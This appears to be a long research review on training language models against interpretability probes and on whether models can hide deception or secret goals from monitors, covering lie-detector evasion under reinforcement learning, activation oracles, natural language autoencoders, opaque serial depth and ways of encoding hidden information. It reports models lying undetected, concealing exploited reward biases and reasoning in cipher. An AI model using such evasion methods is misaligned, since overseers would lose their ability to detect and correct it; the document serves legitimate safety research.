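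The experiment used a new set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies any incident. The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the conversations. Simulated labellers then compared the two answers in each remaining conversation. They scored an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and usually chose the higher-scoring answer.

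If the detector catches a share r of lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r,

which is greater than 1, the value of the truth, only when r is below one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest whenever the detector catches more than about a third of them.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse than this. They wrote several answers to each question and learned to favour those scored highest by a reward model trained on the labellers' choices. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied more than 85% of the time. In one run the detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, so an average lie was worth only 0.29, yet the model lied in 93% of its answers. Lying could still raise its reward because it had learned to write lies that this detector missed. With a detector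 that caught 95% of lies, a model trained in the same way lied in only 8% of its answers.

Besides the detector's accuracy, two other conditions determined whether models became honest or learned to evade detection. The first was how freely the model could experiment. Models trained with DPO saw only one fixed pair of answers per question and couldn't try variations to find out what escaped detection. They lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of detector accuracy. The second was how strongly training penalised departures from an earlier reference model, which had learned from the labellers' preferred answers. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

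Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) used a probe's output in the rewards for reinforcement learning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites their study together with Cundy and Gleave's for the finding that training on probe feedback can produce evasion instead of better behaviour. It attributes the outcome to the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and the penalty for departing from the original model.

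In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the model evaded the detector through the wording of its answers. The detector used the original model's activations on each answer, both to label the data and to evaluate the results. When the penalty for departing from the reference model was very weak, every answer followed the same cautious template, beginning with "Initial reports suggest" and a short phrase from the context. This wording evidently made lies look honest to the detector. The experiment did not test whether the trained model's own activations would have revealed the lies.

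The evasion was also incomplete. In the run where 93% of answers were lies, almost all the lies scored just low enough to escape detection, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those, but with more false positives. Once a lie scores safely below the threshold, training no longer rewards lowering its score further.

### What improved behaviour leaves open

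The most encouraging results come from the experiments with updated probes, where behaviour improved and fresh probes still worked. These results are weaker evidence about concealment than they seem, because once a model has stopped a behaviour, there is no ongoing behaviour to conceal. Finding that harmfulness is still decodable in a model that no longer gives harmful help doesn't show that it would have stayed decodable if the model had kept giving that help.

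The fresh probes measured how well a model's activations distinguish harmful from benign text. A model can recognise harmful text without producing any, and most safe models presumably do. In one answer, the trained Llama model turned a request for a bomb into a harmless recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Detecting dangerous concepts in this way is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model still understands harm, but it differs from detecting that the model is causing harm.

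The model also had an easy way to satisfy the updated probes. The researchers penalised activations that looked harmful, and no reward depended on giving harmful help, so the model could reduce the penalty by talking about cooking, leaving the important parts blank or breaking off into nonsense. To conceal harmful content, it would have had to keep producing that content while representing it in a new way. Gradient descent changes weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so it was unlikely to find this more complicated solution. The outcome could be different when the forbidden behaviour is rewarded, as when cheating on a task raises the score.

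A test of concealment needs the behaviour to continue while training keeps penalising the model whenever a probe learns to detect it. These experiments did not meet both conditions together. The fixed-probe runs come closer, because the harmful behaviour continued, and a fresh probe detected harmfulness as well as it had before training. But the penalty fell to zero once the activations had crossed the fixed boundary by a sufficient margin, so any further hiding would have brought no benefit. In the runs with updated probes, the pressure continued but the behaviour went away.

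The text used for the fresh probes further limits what the fixed-probe result shows. The researchers fitted and tested these probes mainly on answers from an existing dataset, which the trained model read but did not write. These probes could miss harm that the model represents differently in its own answers.

Some bad behaviour survived training against updated probes. Qwen3-14B still contradicted its beliefs on 25–37% of the MASK prompts, and the Llama model trained against one updated linear probe had a harmfulness score of 0.22. These remaining cases would make a better test than the cases where training succeeded. If fresh probes detected the remaining lies as well as they had detected the original model's lies, there would be no sign that training had selected for lies that are hard to detect. If they did worse, researchers would still have to rule out that the remaining lies had been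 the hardest to detect even before training.

Improved behaviour may also be easy to undo. The Zurich and Tübingen team trained several of its improved Llama models further on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the model trained using 16 updated nonlinear probes, but hardly changed for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training. Training against probes had evidently suppressed the harmful behaviour without removing the model's ability to produce it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the later training overrode the small set of weight changes responsible for the improvement.

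Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they cannot tell whether probe-based DPO removed toxic reasoning or left the model with toxic representations that no longer affected its output. In the second case, a probe's high AUROC would come from detecting those representations.

Bailey and colleagues showed that a monitored behaviour could continue while fixed monitors failed to flag it. In a toy network, a variable that the network needed was almost unreadable to refitted linear probes at one layer, where their AUROC was 0.62, but it was readable again at a later layer.

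The toy result shows that a network can need information without keeping it linearly readable at every layer, even when builders refit the probes. The result has two limits. A monitor that covered the later layer would have found the variable, and a nonlinear probe might have found it at the earlier one, as the two-number code illustrates. A toy network also has far less to represent than a language model, so it may be freer to rearrange its representations.

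### Whether to train on probe signals

Developers have to decide whether to use probes in training before these questions are settled. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) for the view that interpretability signals should never be used in training. The worry is that a model will learn to evade the tools used to audit it while its behaviour stays the same, so developers would lose their means of detection and gain nothing.

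Much of the evidence supports this worry. As predicted, training against fixed probes produced a model that gave harmful answers without incurring any penalty, so the penalty alone would have made the training look successful. Reinforcement learning with an imperfect lie detector made models that were mostly honest at the start lie habitually, and the detector missed their lies. Cundy and Gleave also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model's reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor.

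Another advantage of a prohibition is that developers can follow it without knowing how likely evasion is. If training against a probe works, it produces a somewhat better model, which other training methods might also have achieved. If it fails, the developers may not notice, because the probe stops detecting lies whether the model has stopped lying or has learned to hide its lies. They would then deploy a model that still lies, with a monitor they wrongly trust.

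Training a model against a probe does not always destroy the probe's usefulness, so the experiments don't support a blanket ban on that ground. Training against updated probes reduced harmfulness and dishonesty in three models, and fresh probes still worked in all of them. For Mistral, the method also beat DPO when both learned from a few hundred pairs of answers, and DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs. Papadatos and Freedman had already used a linear probe in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Cundy and Gleave consider it generally unwise to optimise against a monitor, but even they obtained honest models when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. They expect developers to adopt such methods anyway because the methods reduce the need for expensive human review, so it is worth finding out when they are safe.

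Research and deployment may also need different rules. Neel Nanda argued in a 2026 post that it is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training, and the Zurich and Tübingen researchers agree that both the benefits and the risks need more experiments. Someone can support this research and still oppose using the technique on a model that people will rely on.

A common compromise is to train against some probes and reserve others for auditing. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional held-out monitoring. The protection depends on how much the reserved monitor differs from the probes used in training. In Wehner and Fritz's runs with a direct penalty, the held-out probes lost about 0.01 of AUROC and the training probes 0.02–0.03, so keeping a probe out of training helped only slightly. A held-out probe trained on the same kind of examples relies on much the same features as the training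 probes, so training that changes those features affects both. A reserved monitor would be more independent if it used other layers, other kinds of examples or a different method.

The successful experiments were also small compared with the training of a leading model. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, training against updated probes lasted at most 50 steps, and a penalty kept each model close to its original version. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak versions of that penalty, although a strong one was among the conditions that favoured honesty in their experiments. They add that lie detectors become more accurate as models grow, which leaves fewer undetected lies to learn from, but that larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

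## What a monitor must know in advance

The researchers who refitted probes in those experiments knew which texts were harmful or dishonest because they had written or selected them. Someone monitoring a deployed model has no such labels. If the information is encoded cryptographically, finding the right decoder can be infeasible even with plenty of labelled examples. In less extreme cases labels would be enough, but they are hard to obtain.

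### Why labels for concealment are scarce

Training adjusts a probe to match labels, so without labels the training has no target. Unlabelled activations still show which directions vary most. But activations vary with topic, language, style and much else, and the variation alone doesn't identify which direction corresponds to concealment. In Kumar's experiments, the direction of greatest variation separated lies from honest answers much worse than probes trained on labelled data did.

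Many properties are easy to label, since anyone can see whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Concealment is harder to label because an answer that conceals something looks ordinary to a reader, so someone must already have caught the model in another way, for example by tracing the consequences of what it did. The cases people catch are also a biased sample. Suppose a model conceals its reasons in 1,000 conversations and investigators catch the 50 clumsiest. A probe trained on those 50 learns to recognise clumsy concealment, and the other 950 may enter the training data labelled "harmless".

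How well a probe works can depend heavily on the examples used to fit it. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report that the original probes had 4% recall at a 1% false positive rate on activations a model had altered. Recall was 15% after refitting the probes on ordinary activations and 99% after refitting them on labelled altered ones.

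The 99% result shows that the information was present and easy to read with a weighted sum, but a monitor could still miss it, as the 4% and 15% results show. Refitting on ordinary activations corrects for drift, but it gave the probes no examples of the altered activations. As in the toxicity experiments, the properties were visible in the text, so a hidden reason might be harder to recover even with labels. Keenan and colleagues also note that anyone who has such labels has already identified the behaviour that the monitor was supposed to catch.

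Researchers can avoid this circle in the laboratory by deliberately making a model deceive, but Smith and colleagues argue that the labels are doubtful even then. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player expects the opponent to believe. An opossum that plays dead also deceives, but by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing nothing more sophisticated than the opossum.

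One of their examples is a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned this to avoid the penalty or just acquired a habit, and only the first would count as "strategic". Role play raises a similar problem, because a model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt meant to make a model lie can also change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is honest.

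Researchers can sometimes settle such cases by changing the situation. For instance, if a model adapts its story when its target becomes sceptical, instinct is a less likely explanation. But each behaviour needs a separate investigation, and builders typically train probes on hundreds of examples.

### Probes trained on constructed examples

One way around the shortage is to train a probe on artificial examples and hope that it also detects real concealment. In the best-known success, from Anthropic in 2024, probes trained on generic pairs of answers predicted when a model was about to act on a planted goal.

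In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a similar approach on a different planted behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, science, cities and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They then trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and used its score to tell which way the model was answering. This probe worked substantially less well than the Anthropic probes.

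A constructed example helps only if the model represents it much as it represents the real case. A model that applies a faulty rule may not represent its answer as a misconception. Similarly, Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on a general set of lies, and those probes did poorly on other kinds of lies.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that training on simple cases and hoping for success on complex ones has often worked in machine learning. But a builder can't tell whether it has worked without testing the probe on confidently labelled examples of strategic deception. A builder who trains a probe on constructed examples therefore still needs real ones to test it.

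### Activations unlike normal ones

Anomaly detection needs no examples of concealment for training. The builder collects activations from behaviour that people trust, and the detector flags new activations that differ too much from them. A common measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

d² = (h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m),

where h is the new activation, m is the average of the trusted ones, and C is the matrix that describes how their numbers vary together. The matrix puts differences on the scale of normal variation. Suppose an activation has two unrelated numbers, both zero on average, with typical spreads (standard deviations) of 10 and 0.1. For a new activation of (5, 0.5), d² is (5/10)² + (0.5/0.1)² = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25. Nearly all of this comes from the second number, which is small but five times its usual spread.

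Johnston and colleagues tested many such detectors on their two models. The trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, all of which the model should answer correctly. The test used hard questions with 12 new names of each type, so the detectors had to flag the faulty rule without flagging unfamiliar names or harder questions. Detection was easier on most tasks when the researchers had used only one name of each type, probably because the detectors could recognise the name.

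One of the better detectors also used the unlabelled test cases and looked for directions in which these varied more than the trusted examples. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for every task outside arithmetic, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detectors tended to succeed on tasks where a straight boundary separated the two ways of answering, so anomaly detection probably helps least where a linear probe trained on labelled data would also do poorly.

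On Mistral, the detector did almost as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.926) as when it gave the wrong one (0.964). It was therefore detecting more than wrong answers, which is encouraging for detecting a model's reasons. But it may have been detecting the type of name, which the model had to represent to choose how to answer.

An activation can be unusual without the model concealing anything. In the questions about city populations, almost all the easy questions happened to have the answer "true" and almost all the hard ones "false". A detector could therefore flag a correct answer as unusual merely because it was "false". In deployment, new topics and new kinds of user would cause similar false positives. An average AUROC of 0.936 also does not show how many cases a detector would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

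The method depends just as heavily on the trusted data. If a model has been concealing something throughout that data, the detector will classify concealment as normal. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to behaviour that appears rarely or begins late than to behaviour that has been present all along. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

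### Asking another model

An activation oracle can draw on a much wider range of training examples than a single probe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after an early layer, the researchers replaced the oracle's activation h with

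h + |h| · v/|v|,

where v is an activation from the model under study and the bars denote a vector's length. The formula keeps the direction of v but rescales it to the length of h.

None of the roughly one million training examples needed a label for whether a model was concealing something. In one task, the oracle received activations from a conversation and answered questions about the model's instructions, which the researchers knew. In a second, it answered yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, so any text could supply examples.

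The oracle had been trained only on activations from models without secrets, so the main test was whether this training carried over to models with them. On 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read model internals. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The oracle equalled or beat the best methods that used only the model's text on two of three secret-keeping tasks, but a text-only method did better on the third.

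The 93% recovery reported in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* came from a different model under easier conditions. The researchers used only five secret words and recorded activations while the models were giving hints, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked directly for the secret. At least half of the models' fine-tuning data came from the word game, compared with 10% for the Gemma models. Karvonen and colleagues used mostly ordinary chat because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually easy-to-read traces in activations.

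Even the 21% depended on some advance knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues knew what sort of secret the model had when they wrote two questions for each task, and they used a separate set of prompts to choose the better one. They also found that for the word game, reading a single token could work better than reading the whole sequence, and that for another secret, reading a shorter selection could work better. An auditor who didn't know the secret could not compare questions or tokens in this way.

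Oracles also guess. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often gave wrong answers. Like other strong decoders, oracles can also answer from reconstructed text, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. Tests with secrets that appear nowhere in the text avoid this problem. In one such test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. It is unclear how much better any decoder could have done, because linear probes had reached only 25% in a similar earlier test.

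### Oracles that learn a blind spot

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle trained on the activations of the model under suspicion gives worse results than one trained on another model's activations. The researchers gave copies of Qwen3-8B the secret words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book", then trained oracles on activations from different copies, using the same general tasks and questions each time. The table shows how often each type of oracle identified the secret of a model trained only on the word game, averaged over several kinds of prompt.

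| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without a secret | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training the oracle on any secretive model made it worse, and much worse if that model had the same secret as the one being read. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse requests for the secret, and these models were harder for every oracle to read.

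A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle itself still identified which of the five words was correct far more often than the 20% expected by chance. The oracle therefore had the information but did not report it, and it often gave a wrong word with confidence. The probability of the correct word recovered most when the researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 alone. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because the secret was present in nearly all its training activations but never in the correct answers.

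Linear probes on the secretive models' own activations were nearly perfect, but this is weaker evidence because the same fine-tuned models appeared in the training and test data. A probe could have learned to recognise each model without decoding its word. Both kinds of probe also needed labels, so the researchers had to know the five words before training the probes.

The oracle trained on the original model did find the words without such labels, so having a version that predates the secret can help. The researchers also subtracted the original model's average activation from the secretive model's and passed the difference through the output step. This ranked the secret word highly when the model was giving hints, but did little better than chance in some other conditions. If a secret arose gradually during a model's main training, developers might not know which earlier version was free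 of it.

### Turning activations into text

An oracle answers only the questions that someone asks. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

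|h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))|²,

the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary of the work, gives the reason for this roundabout method. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, but anyone can measure how well it allows the activation to be rebuilt.

Both copies first learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because training without them tended to be unstable and could produce garbled text. At that stage, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the originals. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

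The descriptions sometimes revealed information that a model used but did not state. In one case, a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that it was using the information in the descriptions. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

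Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, the model suspected a test in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it never voiced the suspicion. The rate for ordinary coding conversations was 4%, or two out of 50, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations. The researchers couldn't know what the model believed, so they checked whether the rate fell when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. It fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

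The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about a fictitious study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Agents given the descriptions could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which agents using earlier tools could not reliably do.

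This audit came close to finding a secret without labels, because the autoencoder's training text contained none of the documents about the fictitious study. The researchers started both copies from the secretive model, so their weights already contained some knowledge of the study. That might have produced a blind spot like the oracle's, but the descriptions still mentioned the biases and sometimes named the study.

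The audit relied on earlier research on the model to choose which layer to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the network, where that research had found a representation of reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor without the earlier research might have chosen the later layer.

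A description can reconstruct an activation well and still omit what matters, because a single yes-or-no fact may account for only a tiny part of the activation's variance, and 20–40% of the variance remains unexplained. The descriptions also contain many false details, although general themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models cannot put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor.

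Compute also limits the method. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about five million. The method is therefore better suited to investigating selected conversations than to monitoring all of them. But an investigation could provide the first labelled examples for a probe that takes little compute to run.

### What should count as recovery

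These results are compatible with two views of how to show that information was not hidden. On one view, it is enough to recover the information using labelled examples. If a linear probe trained on suitable examples catches 99% of cases, the model has not scrambled or removed the information, and the failure to find the probe earlier was due to the builders rather than the model. Investigators can also add each case they catch to the labelled examples, which makes the next one easier to detect.

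On the other view, information counts as decodable only if it can be recovered without labels from the concealed cases. A monitor is meant to find behaviour that nobody has yet identified, so a probe that needs labelled examples of that behaviour can't be trained in time. A probe trained on labels may also compute part of the answer itself, for example by combining facts that the model never combined. Supporters of this view can cite the 15% in the Melbourne results as the figure that a real overseer would have faced.

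The two views are partly about different questions. Success with labels shows that a decoder exists and that training can find it, which rules out the kind of hiding that cryptography allows. It doesn't show that a feasible monitor would have worked, because whoever built the monitor would also have needed to know what to look for. Failure without labels doesn't show that the information is well hidden, since the next label-free method might succeed. On the secret-word task, for example, a better method for reading the same models raised performance from 4% to 21%.

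A blind experiment could distinguish between the two views. One team would train many models, some with secrets of different kinds and some with none. Each secret must affect the model's behaviour without appearing in the text, and the team would confirm the effect by changing the secret inside the model and checking that the behaviour changes. For some of the models, the team would also penalise activations from which refitted probes could read the secret, while still rewarding the behaviour that depends on it.

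A second team would receive the models, ordinary text and perhaps an earlier version of each model, but no information about the secrets. It would have to choose its layers, tokens and questions in advance, then flag the moments when a secret was affecting behaviour, with at most 1% false positives. The first team would train probes on the same activations with full labels and test them on new cases. If both teams achieved high recall, the information that labelled probes could read could also be found without knowing the secrets. If only the first team did, the result would support the view that recovering information with labels is little evidence that a monitor could find it. If neither did, the secrets would be hidden even from the labelled probes.

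The audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly follows this design, because the investigating agents did not know the model's secret objective. But it used one model, put no pressure on its activations, and tested whether the agents could identify the objective, not whether they could flag each moment when it mattered.

The second team could then receive labelled cases a few at a time, to show how many it needed before its recall approached that of the fully labelled probes. If three or four were enough, the first incident uncovered would largely solve the labelling problem. If the team needed hundreds, a model could keep concealing the information long after investigators first caught it doing so.

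## What hiding costs a model

If hiding a fact makes a model perform worse, a builder who can't find the fact still has some protection. The amount of protection depends on how much performance the model loses, which it does mainly because it has to decode information before using it.

### Decoding and coding again

Later layers need more computation to use a coded fact than a plainly stored one, which they can use directly. In the two-number code, where R and Z·R together encode a fact Z, some layer has to multiply the two numbers before a weighted sum can pick out Z. If the result must also stay hidden, a further layer has to encode it again. The code also takes up more of the residual stream's width, using two numbers per fact instead of one, and stronger codes need more.

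An illustrative sum shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a model has 40 layers and needs one layer for each step of reasoning, so it can take 40 steps before it produces a token. If every step needs one extra layer for decoding and another for coding, each step takes three layers and the model has room for only 13. The loss is smaller if only some steps involve hidden information. With n steps in total, of which m are hidden,

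n + 2m ≤ 40.

A model can fit 38 steps in total if one is hidden, and 30 if five are hidden. Consulting a secret once therefore uses little of its depth, while a long hidden plan would use most of it.

This arrangement also exposes the fact, because the residual stream contains it in plain form between decoding and coding. A monitor that reads every layer could find it there, as in the toy network of Bailey and colleagues. To keep the fact hidden throughout, the network has to calculate directly with the coded numbers. This is easy for some operations. If (R, Z·R) encodes Z and (S, W·S) encodes a second fact W, multiplying the first numbers together and the second numbers together gives (R·S, Z·W·R·S), which encodes Z·W without exposing either fact. Checking whether two facts both hold is harder. Cryptographers do it by combining each number in one code with each number in the other and mixing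 in a fresh random sign. This takes four combinations instead of one when each code has two numbers, and 100 when each has ten.

A single MLP could instead use a lookup, with one internal unit for each combination of coded numbers. Two facts in the two-number code have 16 combinations, which is very few for a layer with thousands of units. With ten numbers per fact, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The lookup therefore needs few units for a weak code, but the number grows quickly as the code gets stronger. It would also leave the facts linearly readable in those units, so it would hide them only from monitors that don't read the MLP's internal units.

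Real models may have spare layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that current language models underuse the second half of their layers, and that a deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers instead of doing more of it. Suppose a 40-layer model normally computes only 20 steps, all in its first 20 layers, and hiding each step takes three layers. The model might lose only about a third of its steps, because 13 hidden steps fit in 40 layers. If it never learned to use the later layers, it could fit only six.

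### Opaque serial depth

The sum above assumes that the model cannot extend its reasoning beyond its layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026) measure this limit. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through anything people can read. Inside a transformer, results move forward through the layers and token positions, and they can return from the last layer to the first only as a written token. Reasoning that needs more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text.

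Calculating the depth involves breaking the model down into simple operations with at most two inputs each, marking the tokens as readable, and counting the operations on the longest path between readable points. For example, adding four numbers takes two rounds of addition, so a small layer that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3, the bound rises from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, which is less than a threefold increase for a model 27 times the size.

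Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has developed its own version of the measure and gives a rough formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17).

Width is the number of values in the residual stream, length is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 40 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. Doubling its width adds only 160, while doubling its layers doubles the total. Redwood Research found no open model with ordinary written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

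This measure treats all activations as unreadable, even those a simple probe could decode, so it gives an upper limit on how much reasoning can happen outside the text. Any reasoning that is also hidden from probes has to fit within that limit, along with the computation needed to encode and decode it.

The limit could also disappear if developers changed how models work. In some experimental designs, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of passes. With 1,000 passes, the 40-layer model would have 40,000 layers of computation between readable points. Even if hiding tripled the length of every step, the model could take more than 13,000 steps unseen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that if a model could store activations in a lasting memory, then read and rewrite them, its size would no longer limit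 the depth.

Outsiders have raised this concern about GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out the most extreme designs, but a factor of two is still large. Redwood Research estimates that doubling a model's depth by running its layers twice would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

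### Two measurements that disagree

Two studies measured how hiding information in its activations affected a model's performance. Bailey and colleagues found that a model wrote incorrect SQL database queries more often when more of its layers had to look harmless. Keenan and colleagues found that their model lost at most 3.4 points on general benchmarks.

Both results can be right, because changing how one concept looks to a probe is different from hiding the computation that a hard task needs. An activation has thousands of directions, and later layers may depend very little on the one a probe reads. A model can then shift its activations along that direction without disturbing much else. To write a correct database query, though, it has to keep track across many layers of which tables exist, which columns connect them and what the user asked for. Much of that information is probably hard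 to separate from the fact that the model is writing SQL, so making all those layers look harmless is likely to damage something the query needs.

General benchmarks would not reveal such damage, because answering a trivia question doesn't require the information the model is hiding. A good score shows only that hiding it did little harm to the model's other abilities. The small losses in Melbourne may understate how much performance a model loses when it has to reason with a hidden fact. The SQL result could overstate the loss, because it tests only one way of hiding, and a better way might have kept more of the code correct.

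### Reasoning in ciphered text

Written reasoning offers another way to measure the cost, since a model can hide the meaning of its text as well as of its activations. Redwood Research's measure does not account for hidden meaning in text. It counts tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand, has gained no new kinds of token without human meanings, and has not been altered to use tokens as stand-ins for another kind of data. Ordinary further training doesn't change this classification, even if it makes the reasoning illegible in practice, so a model could reason in cipher without increasing its measured depth.

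In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) prompted and fine-tuned up to 10 models to reason in each of 28 ciphers, then measured their accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy could drop significantly even when the models could accurately translate the ciphered text into English. Guo and colleagues conclude that ciphered reasoning may be an ineffective way for current models to evade monitoring.

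These losses show that changing the form of information can hurt performance, but they are only a rough guide to activations. Models learn to reason in writing largely from ordinary text that people wrote, so they have had little practice reasoning in cipher. Activations have no equivalent standard form. Training shapes them according to what helps later layers, so a network that had developed a coded form from the start might use it as easily as a plain one.

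Training can also adjust activations more directly than text, because gradients pass back through the model's layers but, in standard training, not through the random sampling of each token. Sheffield and colleagues consider this direct adjustment an especially likely way for representations to become hard to monitor.

Activations can also hold far more information than text. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, whereas a residual stream of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can nominally store 65,536 bits. For all these reasons, a code in the activations may burden a model much less than a code in the text.

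A model that writes in cipher, however, hides only its text. Fang and Marks's model apparently worked out each word in English and converted it to cipher near the end of the network, so its middle layers remained readable. Having to conceal those layers too would place an additional burden on a model, which the text experiments did not measure.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption gives an upper reference point for the computation needed to hide information, because it lets a server run a whole language model on a user's prompt without being able to read the prompt. On ordinary processors, computing on encrypted data this way can take thousands or even tens of thousands of times longer than computing on unencrypted data, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*.

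More specialised systems do better. In November 2026, the Belgian company Belfort Labs released Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It is about 70 times slower than an unencrypted equivalent and costs over 600 times as much to run as a typical language model, according to *Wired* figures cited in Volný's *Vznikla AI, která dokáže odpovídat na otázky, aniž by je přečetla*.

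Engineers are reducing these overheads quickly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen et al., September 2026) reports processing 128 encrypted tokens in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) reported doing the same amount of processing in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Generating new text is slower than reading a prompt because the model produces tokens one at a time. *Cachemir* (February 2026) reports 1.61 minutes per new token for a model of the same size.

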